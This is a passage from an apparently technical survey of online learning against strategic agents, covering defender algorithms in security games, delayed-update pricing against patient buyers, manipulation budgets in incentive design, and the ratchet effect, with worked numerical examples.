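If an honest attacker hits target $y$ under defence $x$, then $x^*$ must cover that target at least as well. The attacker's payoff from the attack is the best it can get under $x$, and $x^*$ holds it to that payoff or less at every target. Since more cover means a lower payoff, $x^*_y\ge x_y$. If the attacker gives only an ε-approximate best response, the slope condition weakens this to

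$$x^*_y\;\ge\;x_y-C\varepsilon$$

Each attack therefore cuts away part of the set in which $x^*$ might lie. Haghtalab and colleagues build an algorithm called Clinch on this fact. They also give a simpler version for a defender with one guard to divide among $n$ targets:

1. The defender keeps a lower bound on the cover that each target needs, starting at zero.
2. It adds up the bounds, divides the unassigned share of the guard equally among all the targets, and plays the resulting defence.
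3. It raises the lower bound of the target that the attacker hits to the cover it has just tried there.

Each attack reduces the unassigned share by a factor of $1-1/n$. In the two-target game, an honest attacker produces this search:

| Query | Defence $(x_1,x_2)$ | Payoff from target 1 | Payoff from target 2 | Attack | New lower bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5, 0 |
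| 2 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.5, 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5, 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.5625, 0.4375 | 0.4375 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.5, 0.4375 |
| 5 | 0.531, 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.425 | 1 | 0.531, 0.4375 |
| 6 | 0.547, 0.453 | 0.453 | 0.4375 | 1 | 0.547, 0.4375 |

After six queries, less than 2% of the guard's time remains unassigned. Bringing that share below δ/4 takes about $n\ln(4/\delta)$ queries, which is 600 for 100 targets and δ = 0.01.

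The full version of Clinch also works when the defender can't trade cover freely between targets. It keeps a region of defences that might be $x^*$ and plays the region's centre of gravity. Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that any straight cut through the centre of gravity of a convex region leaves at most $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of its volume. Haghtalab and colleagues show that each cut leaves less than 90% when the attacker makes small errors. When the region becomes very thin along one target's dimension, the algorithm fixes the cover on that target and continues with the rest. Finally, it removes wasted cover by using binary search to lower the cover on each target in turn until the attacker is about to switch to that target.

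The algorithm finds the cover on every target to within δ in about $n\log(Cn/\delta)$ queries. No method could do much better, because describing $n$ numbers to that accuracy takes about $n\log(1/\delta)$ bits, and seeing which of the $n$ targets the agent attacks provides only about $\log n$ bits.

### Earlier methods for myopic attackers

Haghtalab and colleagues compare Clinch with three earlier methods, all designed for agents that always give exact best responses. Joshua Letchford, Vincent Conitzer and Kamesh Munagala published the first in 2009. Avrim Blum, Nika Haghtalab and Ariel Procaccia followed with the second in 2014, and Binghui Peng, Weiran Shen, Pingzhong Tang and Song Zuo published the third in 2019. For each target in turn, these methods learn the best-response region and find the defender's best action within it. They then compare the results across targets.

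To learn the region of target 5, for example, they mostly test whether the attacker hits target 5 under a given defence. If it hits target 8 instead, they record only that it did not hit target 5. Clinch uses that response to raise the lower bound on target 8. It also does not repeat the search for each target, because $x^*$ belongs to all the regions that matter.

The algorithm of Peng and colleagues needs on the order of $n^3L$ queries, where $L$ is the number of bits that describe each coefficient in the attacker's payoffs. Clinch needs about $nL$ queries, up to logarithmic factors, for an approximate answer of reasonable accuracy. Part of this improvement comes from accepting an approximation. To find the exact optimum under the same assumptions, Clinch needs on the order of $n^2L$ queries, which improves on the algorithm of Peng and colleagues by a factor of $n$ instead of $n^2$.

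The advantage is large in simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues ran both algorithms with one guard and between 5 and 100 targets until each was accurate to eight decimal places. In the first set of games, all targets were equally valuable, apart from tiny differences added to keep Peng and colleagues' algorithm numerically stable. In the second set, they drew both sides' values at random.

| | Clinch | Peng and colleagues, equal targets | Peng and colleagues, random targets |
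|---|---|---|---|
| 5 targets | fewer than 100 queries | over 10,000 | over 4,000 |
| 100 targets | fewer than 2,000 queries | over 100 million | over 2 million |

The number of queries Peng and colleagues' algorithm needed grew roughly as $n^3$ with equal targets and $n^2$ with random ones, while the number Clinch needed grew roughly as $n$ in both cases. The simulated attackers were myopic and made no errors, so the results show how fast Clinch learns but not how well it withstands deception.

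### A lie about which target is better

Now suppose the attacker in the two-target game hits target 2 on the first query, getting 0.4 instead of 0.5. The defender concludes that target 2 needs at least half the cover, so it never again puts more than half on target 1. The next defences are (0.25, 0.75), (0.375, 0.625) and so on, approaching an even split. The attacker hits target 1 every time and gets 0.75, then 0.625, falling toward 0.5 a round, compared with about 0.444 if it had been honest.

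The attacker benefits from this lie if γ is above about 0.43. At γ = 0.9, the attacker gives up 0.1 and gains about 0.7 in a long game. Such an attacker would do even better by hitting target 2 in each of the first three rounds. Coverage of target 1 would then never exceed one-eighth, and the attacker's payoff would settle at 0.875.

The defender can remove the attacker's motive to lie by delaying its use of each answer. If it waits 44 rounds, a response today can increase the attacker's later payoffs by at most $0.9^{44}/0.1$, or 0.097. This is less than the 0.1 the attacker would lose by hitting target 2 at the even split, so it hits target 1. The three-round plan starts with the same lie, so it fails too.

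The attacker can still tell smaller lies. On the fourth query, at (0.5625, 0.4375), hitting target 1 would lower the attacker's payoff by only 0.0125. A defender who believed the answer would set the lower bound on target 1 at 0.5625, slightly above the correct 0.556. But this error would raise the attacker's payoff by less than 0.006 a round in the long run. In general, a false attack can push a lower bound above the true value by at most $C\varepsilon$. Clinch subtracts this amount from each new bound, while the simpler version only keeps the total error across all targets small.

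After the search, the defender still has to avoid the border on which $x^*$ lies. It picks the target where an attack would hurt it least and lowers the cover there slightly. In the example this is target 2, and reducing its cover from 0.444 to 0.424 gives the attacker 0.460 there and 0.444 at target 1. An attacker that gives up at most 0.01 a round must then attack target 2, and the defender earns 0.942 instead of the 0.944 it would earn if it could rely on ties.

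### Searching while playing a good defence

BatchedClinch, the version that Haghtalab and colleagues designed for patient attackers, creates its delay in the cheapest of the ways described earlier: the defender plays each query once and spends the wait on the best defence found so far. It works in stages:

1. In each stage, the defender sets a target for its loss per round, starting at 1/2 and halving it each time.
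2. It runs Clinch to the accuracy that this requires, starting from the small region that the previous stage left.
3. After each query, it plays its current best defence for about $T_\gamma\ln(T_\gamma/\varepsilon)$ rounds and ignores the attacker's responses to it.
4. At the end of the stage, it adopts the new defence, with the cover slightly reduced on its preferred target.

As in the earlier search with shrinking errors, the total cost of waiting stays bounded however many stages there are. The regret is of order $n(\log T+T_\gamma)$, up to further logarithmic factors. (The introduction to the paper leaves out the factor $n$ on $T_\gamma$, but the theorem includes it.)

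For 10 targets, a horizon of 100 and a million rounds, the theorem gives about 48,000 if we keep the logarithms but set $C$, $W$ and the unknown constants to 1. Repeating each query throughout the wait gives about 191,000 under the same assumptions. For a billion rounds, the first figure barely changes and the second rises to about 430,000.

The guarantee is conservative for small games. In the two-target example with γ = 0.9, $C$ is 1.25 and $W$ is 0.444, and the formula gives a wait of 110 rounds after each query in the first stage. The simple version of Clinch would need 11 queries to reach that stage's accuracy, so the stage would last about 1,200 rounds. The published rule leaves every target unguarded during these waits. The proof already counts each of these rounds as a total loss, so the defender could play any fixed defence instead and keep the guarantee.

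### People who change their data

Strategic classification includes the earlier games in which agents alter their data, at some loss to themselves, to get past a spam filter or raise a score. Haghtalab and colleagues adopt the model of *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, in which the principal commits to a vector of weights θ. An agent whose true label is negative, such as a spammer, changes its features from $z$ to $\hat z$ to raise its score, while one whose true label is positive reports its features honestly. The principal then learns the true label and suffers a loss that depends on how badly the score fits it.

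With one feature and a quadratic cost, the agent's payoff is

$$\theta\hat z-\frac{\alpha}{2}(\hat z-z)^2$$

The agent's myopic best response is to shift the feature by θ/α. If it shifts by $e$ more or less than this, it loses $\alpha e^2/2$, so an ε-approximate best response is off by at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\alpha}$. For α = 1 and ε = 0.01, this bound is about 0.14. The principal's loss changes gradually with the features, so the errors are pointwise.

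The principal doesn't know the agent's costs, so it can't calculate how changing the weights would affect its loss. It uses a method called gradient descent without a gradient, which requires only the loss from the weights it tried. Each round, it tries weights a short distance from its current ones in a random direction, observes the loss, and then moves its current weights in the opposite direction by an amount proportional to that loss. Suppose there is one weight, and the loss is 0.52 after a small increase and 0.48 after a small decrease. Each step is mostly noise, but the principal moves the weight down slightly further after trying an increase than it moves it up after trying a decrease, so on average the weight falls, which reduces the loss.

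A small error in the observed loss adds a small bias to the average step. To create the delay, Haghtalab and colleagues run $D$ copies of the method in rotation. For $d$ features, each copy has regret of order $\sqrt d\,(T/D)^{3/4}$, so the total is of order

$$D\cdot\sqrt d\,\Big(\frac TD\Big)^{3/4}=D^{1/4}\sqrt d\,T^{3/4}$$

Since $D$ is close to $T_\gamma$ apart from logarithmic factors, this bound is $\tilde O(T_\gamma^{1/4}\sqrt d\,T^{3/4})$ for a long game, where the tilde means that logarithmic factors are omitted. Ignoring those factors, a horizon of $T_\gamma = 100$ rounds makes the bound only about 3 times the bound for a myopic agent.

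But in short games, each copy has little time to learn. The proof sets ε at about $T^{-2.5}$, which is $10^{-10}$ for 10,000 rounds. With γ = 0.9 and the other constants set to 1, $D$ is 261, so each copy plays only about 38 rounds. Algorithms with regret of order $\sqrt T$ exist for the myopic problem, but Haghtalab and colleagues leave open whether those algorithms can tolerate these errors.

Besides a spammer, the returning agent could be a tutoring school that prepares one group of students after another for an exam, and so cares about how the exam's scoring will change.

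### General games with finitely many actions

The shortcut for security games does not work in every game. In the earlier game with Up and Down, the principal does best by mixing the two evenly when the agent answers Right, and by always playing Up when the agent answers Left. No single mix is best in both regions, so the principal has to search each one separately.

Haghtalab and colleagues consider a principal with $m+1$ basic actions that can play any mix of them. Their method has three steps:

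1. The principal tries many random mixes, in the hope that one falls well inside the region that contains its best action.
2. Starting from each of these mixes, it looks for its best action within that region by checking whether the agent still gives the same response. It treats mixes near the edge as outside the region, so that it doesn't settle on a border.
3. It plays the most profitable mix it has found. If the agent ever gives an unexpected response, the principal drops that mix and moves to the next best.

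The first step is why the guarantee worsens so quickly as the number of actions grows. Suppose the right region is large enough to contain a ball of radius 0.04, and a random mix has to land within 0.02 of the centre. The chance of this falls steeply:

| Basic actions | Chance that a random mix is close enough |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 690 |
| 6 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 11 | 1 in 35 billion |

The regret is of order $T_\gamma(\sqrt m/V+m^3)$, up to logarithmic factors, where $V$ is the volume of the smaller ball. The theorem as printed has an extra factor of $T_\gamma$ on the $m^3$ term, but the paper's summary table omits it, and running $D$ copies in rotation doesn't introduce it. The principal must also know how far an error of ε can move the borders of the region, which may be hard to judge in advance.

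The methods of Blum and colleagues and of Peng and colleagues depend only on the logarithm of $1/V$, which is far better. But the first works only for security games, and the second appears to need exact responses. A designer with more than a few actions should therefore look for special structure in the game before relying on the general method.

### Changing types and hidden actions

In all the games so far in this section, the principal knows its own payoffs and sees the agent's response. Wu and colleagues assume neither. In their model, the agent draws a new private type every round, and play proceeds as follows:

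1. The principal announces a table with one row for each type. Each row gives the probabilities with which it will choose its own actions.
2. The agent reports a type, truthfully or not, and the principal draws an action from that row.
3. The agent sees the principal's action and takes an action of its own, which the principal doesn't see.
4. An outcome follows. The principal sees the outcome and its own payoff, but not the agent's.

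The agent knows the whole game and the principal's learning rule. The principal knows which types, actions and outcomes are possible, but not how often each type occurs, what the agent wants or how its own payoffs depend on the actions. The principal's benchmark is the highest average payoff it could get from a myopic agent using any table. The revelation principle, a standard result, implies that the principal can reach this benchmark with a table under which every type does best by reporting honestly.

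An agent reports by choosing a row in a table, and a patient agent may choose the wrong row to influence later tables. Wu and colleagues prevent large lies with a delay, during which the principal either keeps the same table or switches to a dummy table in which every action is equally likely. The principal must then learn each type's preferences from reports that are nearly honest for the current round.

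To do so, it uses *sector tests*. Scaling the agent's payoffs, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change which row it prefers, so a type is a direction. If the principal has three actions, that direction is an angle on a circle. Suppose there are two types, at 40° and 100°. The principal starts from equal probabilities and tilts one row slightly towards 90° and the other towards 270°. Each type picks the row closer to its own angle, so both pick the first, and the principal learns that both angles lie between 0° and 180°. It then tilts the rows towards 45° and 135°. The 40° type picks the first row and the 100° type picks the second, so the principal learns that one angle lies between 0° and 90° and the other between 90° and 180°. It keeps halving these sectors until it knows the angles precisely.

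If there are three or more types, the table has enough rows for a sharper test. To check for types with angles between 0° and 45°, the principal tilts three rows towards −22.5°, 22.5° and 67.5°. An agent picks the 22.5° row only if its angle lies in that range. The principal repeats each test for many rounds so that even rare types appear. With more than three actions, each type has several angles. The principal estimates one set of angles at a time and then works out which angles belong to the same type. While it tests one type, it includes rows that suit the types it has already identified, so that their reports don't distort the result.

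The principal then looks for the most profitable table. In Wu and colleagues' method, it is cautious about the agent's payoffs and optimistic about its own. It considers only tables under which every type would strictly prefer honesty, for all agent payoffs that fit its estimates. This keeps it away from borders where a type could switch rows and lose almost nothing. Among these tables, it picks the one with the highest plausible payoff to itself, given what it has earned so far. If the table does worse than hoped, the principal lowers its estimate. It plays each table for a block of rounds but learns only from the first round, which creates the delay.

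The expected regret is at most a constant times $\sqrt T(\log T)^3$. Wu and colleagues contrast this with results on contract design, where a principal that receives no reports may have regret that grows almost as fast as $T$. The bound is compatible with Bollini and colleagues' impossibility result because the principal in Wu and colleagues' model can offer each type a different row, and the constant in the bound depends on the game.

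The guarantee needs several assumptions about that game:

- The numbers of types and actions are finite, and every type occurs with positive probability.
- Each type cares which action the principal takes, and has a single best reply to each one.
- No two types have the same direction or exactly opposite directions.
- Some table makes honesty strictly best for every type, with a margin to spare.

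Two types that want nearly the same thing satisfy these conditions, but the principal may need a very long time to tell them apart. The constant in the bound also grows exponentially with the size of the game. Even with a constant of 1, the bound $\sqrt T(\log T)^3$ would be smaller than $T$ only in games of more than about 24 million rounds. The schedule is also slow. In a game of about 168,000 rounds, the principal spends 117,649 on sector tests and updates its table only 1,000 times in the remaining rounds.

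## When the agent's patience is unknown or its manipulation is limited

A delay protects the principal only if it is long enough, and the required length depends on γ, which the principal can't observe. The principal can't safely estimate γ from the agent's behaviour either, because a patient agent can act like an impatient one. It therefore has to guess γ, unless it is a seller and uses Monotone, which doesn't need γ but has regret that grows as $\sqrt T$.

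### What a wrong guess costs

In BatchedBinarySearch, a buyer with $w$ = 0.8 and γ = 0.9 can profit from lying to a seller who underestimates γ. A seller who knows γ waits 37 rounds after its opening offer of 0.5, but one who believes γ is 0.5 waits only 5. If the buyer refuses the second seller's opening offer, it gives up 0.3 but lowers the next offer, in round 7, from 0.625 to 0.375. By round 19, the lower prices have already saved the buyer 0.50 after discounting, which is more than the 0.3 it gave up.

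The seller allows for lies of up to 0.25, so after this one lie it concludes that $w$ is at most 0.75. Even if the buyer is honest from then on, the price never rises above 0.75, and the seller loses at least 0.05 in every remaining round, or about 50,000 over a million rounds. The seller can't detect the mistake from the record, because the false refusal looks like a small lie that the seller allows for, told by a buyer worth just under 0.75.

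Now suppose the seller believes γ is 0.999. It waits 8,295 rounds after the first offer and 8,582 after the second, giving the good away throughout. This costs it about 13,500, compared with 62 for a seller who knows γ. A game of 10,000 rounds would end before the seller could use the second answer.

Overestimating the agent's patience is still safer than underestimating it, because a delay that works for a patient agent also works for a less patient one. The loss then depends on the guessed horizon rather than the length of the game, so a principal with a reliable upper limit on γ should use that limit. Without such a limit, the only safe guess is a horizon close to $T$, but the principal then learns too late to benefit.

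### Searching with many delays at once

Haghtalab and colleagues avoid the guess by running about $\log_2 T$ searches side by side, each with its own delay. Trying the delays one after another would not work, because the principal can't tell from the record when a delay was too short. They call each search a thread and name the version for security games MultithreadedClinch. Thodoris Lykouris, Vahab Mirrokni and Renato Paes Leme devised the method of parallel searches in 2018 for learners whose data someone has partly corrupted.

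The pricing version is the easiest to follow. Suppose that $w$ = 0.8 and that this buyer tells large lies only when the delay is under 8 rounds. Partway through the game, the threads might have reached these ranges:

| Thread | Rounds it plays | Delay | Range for $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7, … | 2 | 0.12 to 0.13 |
| 2 | 2, 6, 10, 14, … | 4 | 0.41 to 0.43 |
| 3 | 4, 12, 20, 28, … | 8 | 0.79 to 0.81 |
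| 4 | 8, 24, 40, 56, … | 16 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| 5 | 16, 48, 80, 112, … | 32 | 0.60 to 0.90 |

The fast threads have finished first, but their ranges are wrong because the buyer manipulated them. The slow threads have correct but wider ranges. Once a thread finishes its search, the seller uses its rounds to earn revenue. To set a price for those rounds, the seller first checks whether all five ranges overlap. They don't, so it drops thread 1 and checks again. The remaining ranges still don't overlap, so it drops thread 2. The ranges of threads 3 to 5 overlap between 0.79 and 0.81, so the seller charges slightly less than 0.79.

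The seller doesn't need to know which threads are reliable. The true value lies in the range of every thread that is slow enough, so those ranges always overlap. The seller therefore stops dropping threads at or before the fastest reliable one. If it stops early because a false range overlaps with the true ones, the overlap still lies inside the range of thread 3. Misled threads also can't take much time, because each needs only a limited number of queries to finish.

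With 10 targets, a horizon of 100 and a million rounds, the regret bound for known γ comes to about 1,100 if we leave out constants and minor logarithms. Without knowledge of γ it comes to about 16,000. In general, the bound rises from order $n(\log T+T_\gamma)$ to order

$$n\log T\,(\log T+T_\gamma)$$

Part of the increase comes from running $\log_2 T$ searches instead of one. The factor on $T_\gamma$ comes from each thread's fixed delay. BatchedClinch starts with short waits and lengthens them as the possible loss shrinks. The thread that the multi-search method relies on can't do this, so from its first query it must wait as long as the final accuracy of about $1/T$ requires. Haghtalab and colleagues leave open whether another method could avoid the extra factor.

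The published argument has two gaps. Threads that have finished searching use the other threads' new ranges at once, so an answer in a slow thread can affect the next round. The principal could fix this by holding back each new range for the delay of the thread that produced it. The proof also assumes that the overlap contains the right answer, which may be untrue when one of the ranges is false. A seller loses little from this, because buyers lie to bring the price down and a slightly low price still sells. In a security game, a small error near a border can send the attack to the wrong target, so the defender would need a wider safety margin than the overlap suggests.

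For a buyer with a fixed value, the regret without knowledge of γ is of order $\log T\,(\log T+T_\gamma)$, up to further logarithms. If the value changes every round, the regret stays at $\sqrt T+T_\gamma$, so not knowing γ increases the regret by only logarithmic factors. The method needs a learner that keeps a set of remaining possibilities, since the principal must compare these sets across threads. Haghtalab and colleagues don't extend the method to strategic classification, where the learner keeps only its current weights.

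### Other ways to discount

A constant γ is a convenient assumption, but the delay argument needs much less. If the agent puts weight $\gamma_t$ on round $t$, a $D$-delayed rule limits what it will give up in that round to

$$\varepsilon_t=\frac{1}{\gamma_t}\sum_{s\ge t+D}\gamma_s$$

The numerator is the total weight of the rounds that the response can influence. A delay works if this total is small compared with the weight of the current round.

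Haghtalab and colleagues mention present bias as one reason why agents discount. Economists usually use the term to mean that people favour the current round more strongly than a constant γ implies. A common model keeps the current round's weight at 1 and multiplies the weights of all later rounds by an extra factor, such as 0.5. This makes lying less attractive, so a delay designed for the constant γ is more than long enough. The delay may be too short if an agent discounts more slowly than γ implies. The table gives the shortest delay that achieves each ε.

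| Weight on a payoff $k$ rounds ahead | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.9^k$ | 44 | 66 | 88 |
| $0.5\times0.9^k$ (present bias) | 38 | 59 | 81 |
| $1/(1+k)^2$ | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| $1/(1+k)$ | 90% of the game | 99% of the game | 99.9% of the game |

With weights of $1/(1+k)^2$, the delay grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. A search that halves its possible loss at each stage must then double its wait, so every stage adds about the same loss, and the total loss grows with $\log T$ instead of staying bounded. With weights of $1/(1+k)$, the distant future never becomes negligible, so a delay doesn't help.

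The last three rows also require the assumption that the agent expects to keep to its plan. An agent with these weights changes its priorities as time passes, so it may not carry out its own plan. In the proof that delay works, the agent copies its old responses while the principal waits, and an agent that foresees its own change of mind cannot count on doing this.

Drutsa avoids this difficulty by studying weights tied to fixed rounds. If each weight is a constant or shrinking fraction of the one before, some fixed number of repeated offers deters large lies throughout the game, and the pricing rule PRRFES keeps its regret of order $\log\log T$. An advertiser whose campaign is winding down might discount this way.

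This can fail if the fractions rise. For the buyer who weights round $t$ by $1/(t(t+1))$, the seller would have to repeat a refused price more than $t^2$ times, which is over 100 times for a price refused in round 10 and over 10,000 for one refused in round 100. The delay before the seller can use an answer grows just as fast. For ε = 0.1, the seller could use an answer from round 1 in round 20 and an answer from round 20 in round 4,200, but could not use an answer from round 4,200 until after round 176 million. Yet all rounds together weigh only twice as much as the first, so by the usual measure this buyer's horizon is two rounds. The horizon measures how much the agent cares about the future in total, but the delay depends on how that weight is spread across rounds.

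### Whether the agent is less patient than the principal

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the agent discounts future payoffs and the principal doesn't. Drutsa, like Amin and colleagues, defends this assumption on the grounds that online advertisers are impatient. The lower bound for pricing shows that low regret can't be guaranteed without the assumption, but it doesn't show that real buyers are impatient.

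Ordinary time preference provides almost none of the impatience that the theory needs. If an advertiser discounts money at 10% a year and meets the same seller 1,000 times a day, its horizon is about 3.5 million rounds, or nine and a half years. The impatience has to come from ads that lose their value quickly or from advertisers who leave. If campaigns last a month on average, the horizon is about 30,000 rounds, less than 1% of a ten-year game. But an agency that runs campaign after campaign also cares about the prices its next client will pay, so its horizon is much longer than a month.

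The principal may even be the less patient side. The head of a regulator may serve four years while the company they face expects to operate for decades, and a small publisher may need this month's revenue to pay its bills. Stackelberg regret doesn't capture this problem because it counts every round equally, while the delayed rules incur most of their losses at the start. In the earlier run of BatchedBinarySearch, the seller gave the good away in 77 of the first 79 rounds. A seller with the buyer's γ of 0.9 would put over 99.9% of its weight on those 79 rounds.

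A designer has to judge the ratio of $T_\gamma$ to $T$. For this, the designer would do better with a rough upper limit on how long agents stay, and some idea of whether they return under another name, than with any general view about which agents are impatient.

### A game in which every action can shift the estimate

In *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, Arda Güçlü, Subhonmesh Bose and Tamer Başar make no assumption about γ. Their agent doesn't discount future payoffs, and they instead limit how far it can deviate from its myopic best response over the whole game.

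In each round the principal chooses a number $x$ and the agent a number $y$. Both want the sum to be close to the agent's private type, ζ, but each would like the other to contribute more of it. They try to keep these costs low:

$$\text{principal: }(\zeta-x-y)^2+2x^2+\beta y^2\qquad\qquad \text{agent: }(\zeta-x-y)^2+y^2$$

The principal commits to a formula for setting $x$ from $y$ and $\hat\zeta$, its current estimate of the type $\zeta$. With β = 3/2, the formula is $x=(\hat\zeta-y)/3$. If the estimate is correct, the agent's myopic best response gives the principal the lowest cost it could achieve by choosing both $x$ and $y$ itself. The principal sees $y$ only with random noise, so it has to learn $\zeta$ gradually.

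Let $m$ be the agent's deviation from its myopic best response. Apart from a constant due to noise, the agent's expected cost in a round is

$$\frac{13}{9}\,m^2+\frac1{13}\,(\hat\zeta-3\zeta)^2$$

The left term is what the agent loses by deviating, and the right term shows why it might deviate. The agent wants the principal to believe its type is three times its true value, because the principal would then cover all of ζ by itself.

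*Learning Against a Strategic Agent in Principal-Agent Games* (Velicheti, Bose and Başar, 2026) studies the same game with a principal that uses an *explore-then-commit* rule, which learns for $N$ rounds and then keeps its final estimate for good. Against a myopic agent, this gives regret of order $\sqrt T$. The squared error of the estimate after $N$ rounds is about $1/N$, so the principal loses about $N$ while learning and $T/N$ afterwards, and $N=\sqrt T$ balances the two. Against an agent that looks ahead, regret can grow in proportion to $T$, because the agent may benefit from forcing that outcome.

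A calculation with β = 3/2 and ζ = 1 shows why. Suppose the principal learns during the first 100 of 10,000 rounds, keeps its estimate fixed during those rounds, and considers types up to 3 possible. The agent does best to push the final estimate to about 2.9. It loses about 114 by doing this during the learning rounds and gains about 3,040 afterwards. The principal then loses about 1.4 in each of the remaining 9,900 rounds, three times its loss per round with full information.

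### Limiting the manipulation directly

Güçlü and colleagues give the agent a *manipulation budget*, $C_T$, for the whole game. With β = 3/2, the agent must satisfy

$$\frac{13}{9}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}m_t^2\Big]\le C_T$$

The left side is the total the agent gives up by deviating. An agent that always plays ε-approximate best responses gives up at most $\varepsilon T$, so a budget is related to the earlier notion of near-honesty. Here, though, the limit is a property of the agent and does not come from the principal's learning rule.

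They prove that the lowest regret the principal can guarantee is of order

$$\max\{\log T,\ \min\{C_T,T\}\}$$

Ignoring constants, in a game of a million rounds, a budget of 5 makes no difference, because $\log T$ is larger, at about 14. A budget of 1,000 causes a regret of about 1,000. A budget of more than a million does no further harm, because a rational agent would not give up more to manipulate than it would lose by playing honestly. Regret per round therefore shrinks to zero if the budget grows more slowly than $T$. Pricing similarly requires $T_\gamma$ to grow more slowly than $T$.

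The $\log T$ term comes from noise. The average of $t$ noisy observations has a squared error of about $1/t$, and these errors add up to about $\log T$. An agent's deviations reveal something about its type, because they depend on it, but Güçlü and colleagues show that this extra information can't reduce the worst-case regret below order $\log T$.

The proof of the $C_T$ term uses the fact that one agent can imitate another. Suppose a principal had very low regret against two agents, one with ζ = 1 and the other with ζ = 1.1. Regret in this game equals, up to constant factors, the sum of the squared estimation errors and squared deviations, so the principal's estimates must be accurate for both agents, and neither agent can be deviating much. The agent with ζ = 1 can then imitate the other by adding 0.046 to its action in every round. The principal sees the same data as it would from the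 agent with ζ = 1.1, so its estimate rises to about 1.1.

Over 10,000 rounds, this imitation uses about 31 of the agent's budget and saves it about 300. An agent with a budget of at least 31 would therefore imitate the other type instead of staying close to honest, which contradicts the assumption of low regret. The agent's gain grows in proportion to the gap between the types, while the budget it uses grows with the square of the gap. So for any budget, there is a gap small enough that the agent can imitate the other type within its budget and still benefit, and the principal can't do well against both types.

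If the budget grows in proportion to $T$, the bound holds even when the agent falls short of its best plan by a small constant amount per round. The argument depends on the principal's formula for $x$, which Güçlü and colleagues keep fixed so that only the learning varies. They leave open whether a principal that also changed the formula could do better.

### Why a simple average is enough

A very simple rule achieves the best possible order of regret. After each round, the principal removes the part of the agent's action that was a reaction to its own estimate, and then averages what is left over all rounds so far. With β = 3/2 and $Y_s$ as the noisy observation of the agent's action in round $s$, the estimate is

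$$\hat\zeta_t=\frac{13}{6}\cdot\frac1t\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\Big(Y_s+\frac2{13}\hat\zeta_s\Big)$$

If the result lies outside the range of possible types, the principal uses the nearest possible type. The formula contains neither $C_T$ nor γ, so the principal doesn't need to know how much the agent can manipulate.

It works because no deviation keeps its full influence. A deviation of 1 in the first round shifts the average by 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, and the squares of all these shifts add up to only about 0.64. An agent can do more harm by spreading its deviations over many rounds, but a classical result called Hardy's inequality limits the total:

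$$\sum_{t=2}^{T}\Big(\frac1t\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}m_s\Big)^2\le 4\sum_{t=1}^{T}m_t^2$$

The sum of the squared shifts in the average can therefore never exceed four times the sum of the squared deviations that caused them. Explore-then-commit has no such limit. If the principal learns for 100 rounds out of 10,000, a constant deviation in those 100 rounds shifts the estimate equally in the other 9,900, so the same ratio is 99. If the principal keeps learning, the agent must keep accepting losses to deceive it.

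Like the noisy records in the earlier auctions, averaging lets each response affect the estimate immediately, but only slightly. It suits this game because, unlike in pricing, the principal's loss changes smoothly with its estimate. A limited manipulation budget is also a strong assumption, and a principal would need some reason to believe it, such as audits that catch large or persistent deviations.

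### When manipulation helps the principal

A larger budget makes the best achievable guarantee worse, but it can improve the results of a badly designed rule. Güçlü and colleagues show this with a principal that uses only the latest observation and fails to multiply it by 13/6. The agent's type is either 1 or −1, and β is again 3/2. If the agent is honest, the estimate averages only 0.46 times the true type. The agent wants an estimate three times its type, so its manipulation pushes the estimate away from zero and towards the true type.

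| Budget per round | Principal's average regret per round |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1461 |
| 0.0003 | 0.1457 |
| 0.01 | 0.1546 |

With a budget of 0.0003 a round, the agent raises the average estimate from 0.462 to 0.476 of the true type. The deviation also harms the principal directly, because the agent no longer takes the action that the principal's formula was meant to produce. For small deviations, the better estimate slightly outweighs this harm. As the deviations get larger, the harm grows faster than the benefit, and the principal does best when the budget is about 0.0003.

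The improvement is only about 0.3%, and it depends on the game. With β = 2, manipulation hurts the principal from the start. A principal that used the averaging rule to correct the bias itself would reduce its average regret against an honest agent almost to zero in a long game.

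## When the principal cannot promise how it will use what it learns

The delays, penalties and averages described so far protect a principal only if it keeps to them, and it has the most reason to abandon a rule once the rule has worked. For example, a seller that has just seen a buyer accept a price of 0.75 could drop its announced schedule and never charge less again. A buyer who expects this may refuse 0.75, and then the seller learns nothing.

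Economists call this the *ratchet effect*, after the toothed wheel that turns only one way. An agent who performs well, or buys at a high price, faces a tougher demand next time, so it holds back. Factory workers knew about this long before theorists did. *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field* (Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete, 2025) quotes a worker in Stanley Mathewson's 1931 study who said the only protection was "never to work at anything like full capacity".

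### A buyer who expects the price to rise

Suppose a buyer's value is either 1 or 0.4, with equal probability, and the game lasts two rounds. The seller knows these odds but not the buyer's value, and it chooses each round's price only when that round begins. In round 2 it will charge 1 if it is sure the value is high and 0.4 if it is sure the value is low.

The seller opens at 0.7, which a low-value buyer refuses. A high-value buyer who accepts gains 0.3 now and nothing in round 2, because the price goes up to 1. If it refuses, the seller takes it for a low-value buyer and charges 0.4, which gives it a discounted gain of 0.6γ. It therefore reveals itself only if

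$$0.3\ge 0.6\,\gamma,\qquad\text{which is the same as}\qquad \gamma\le\tfrac12$$

When buyers are more patient, the seller can still separate high-value buyers from low-value ones by opening at a lower price. A high-value buyer accepts any opening price up to 1 − 0.6γ, which is 0.46 when γ = 0.9. If the seller discounts at the same rate, it expects to earn 0.86 over the two rounds by opening at 0.46. With a binding promise to charge 1 in both rounds, it would have expected to earn 0.95.

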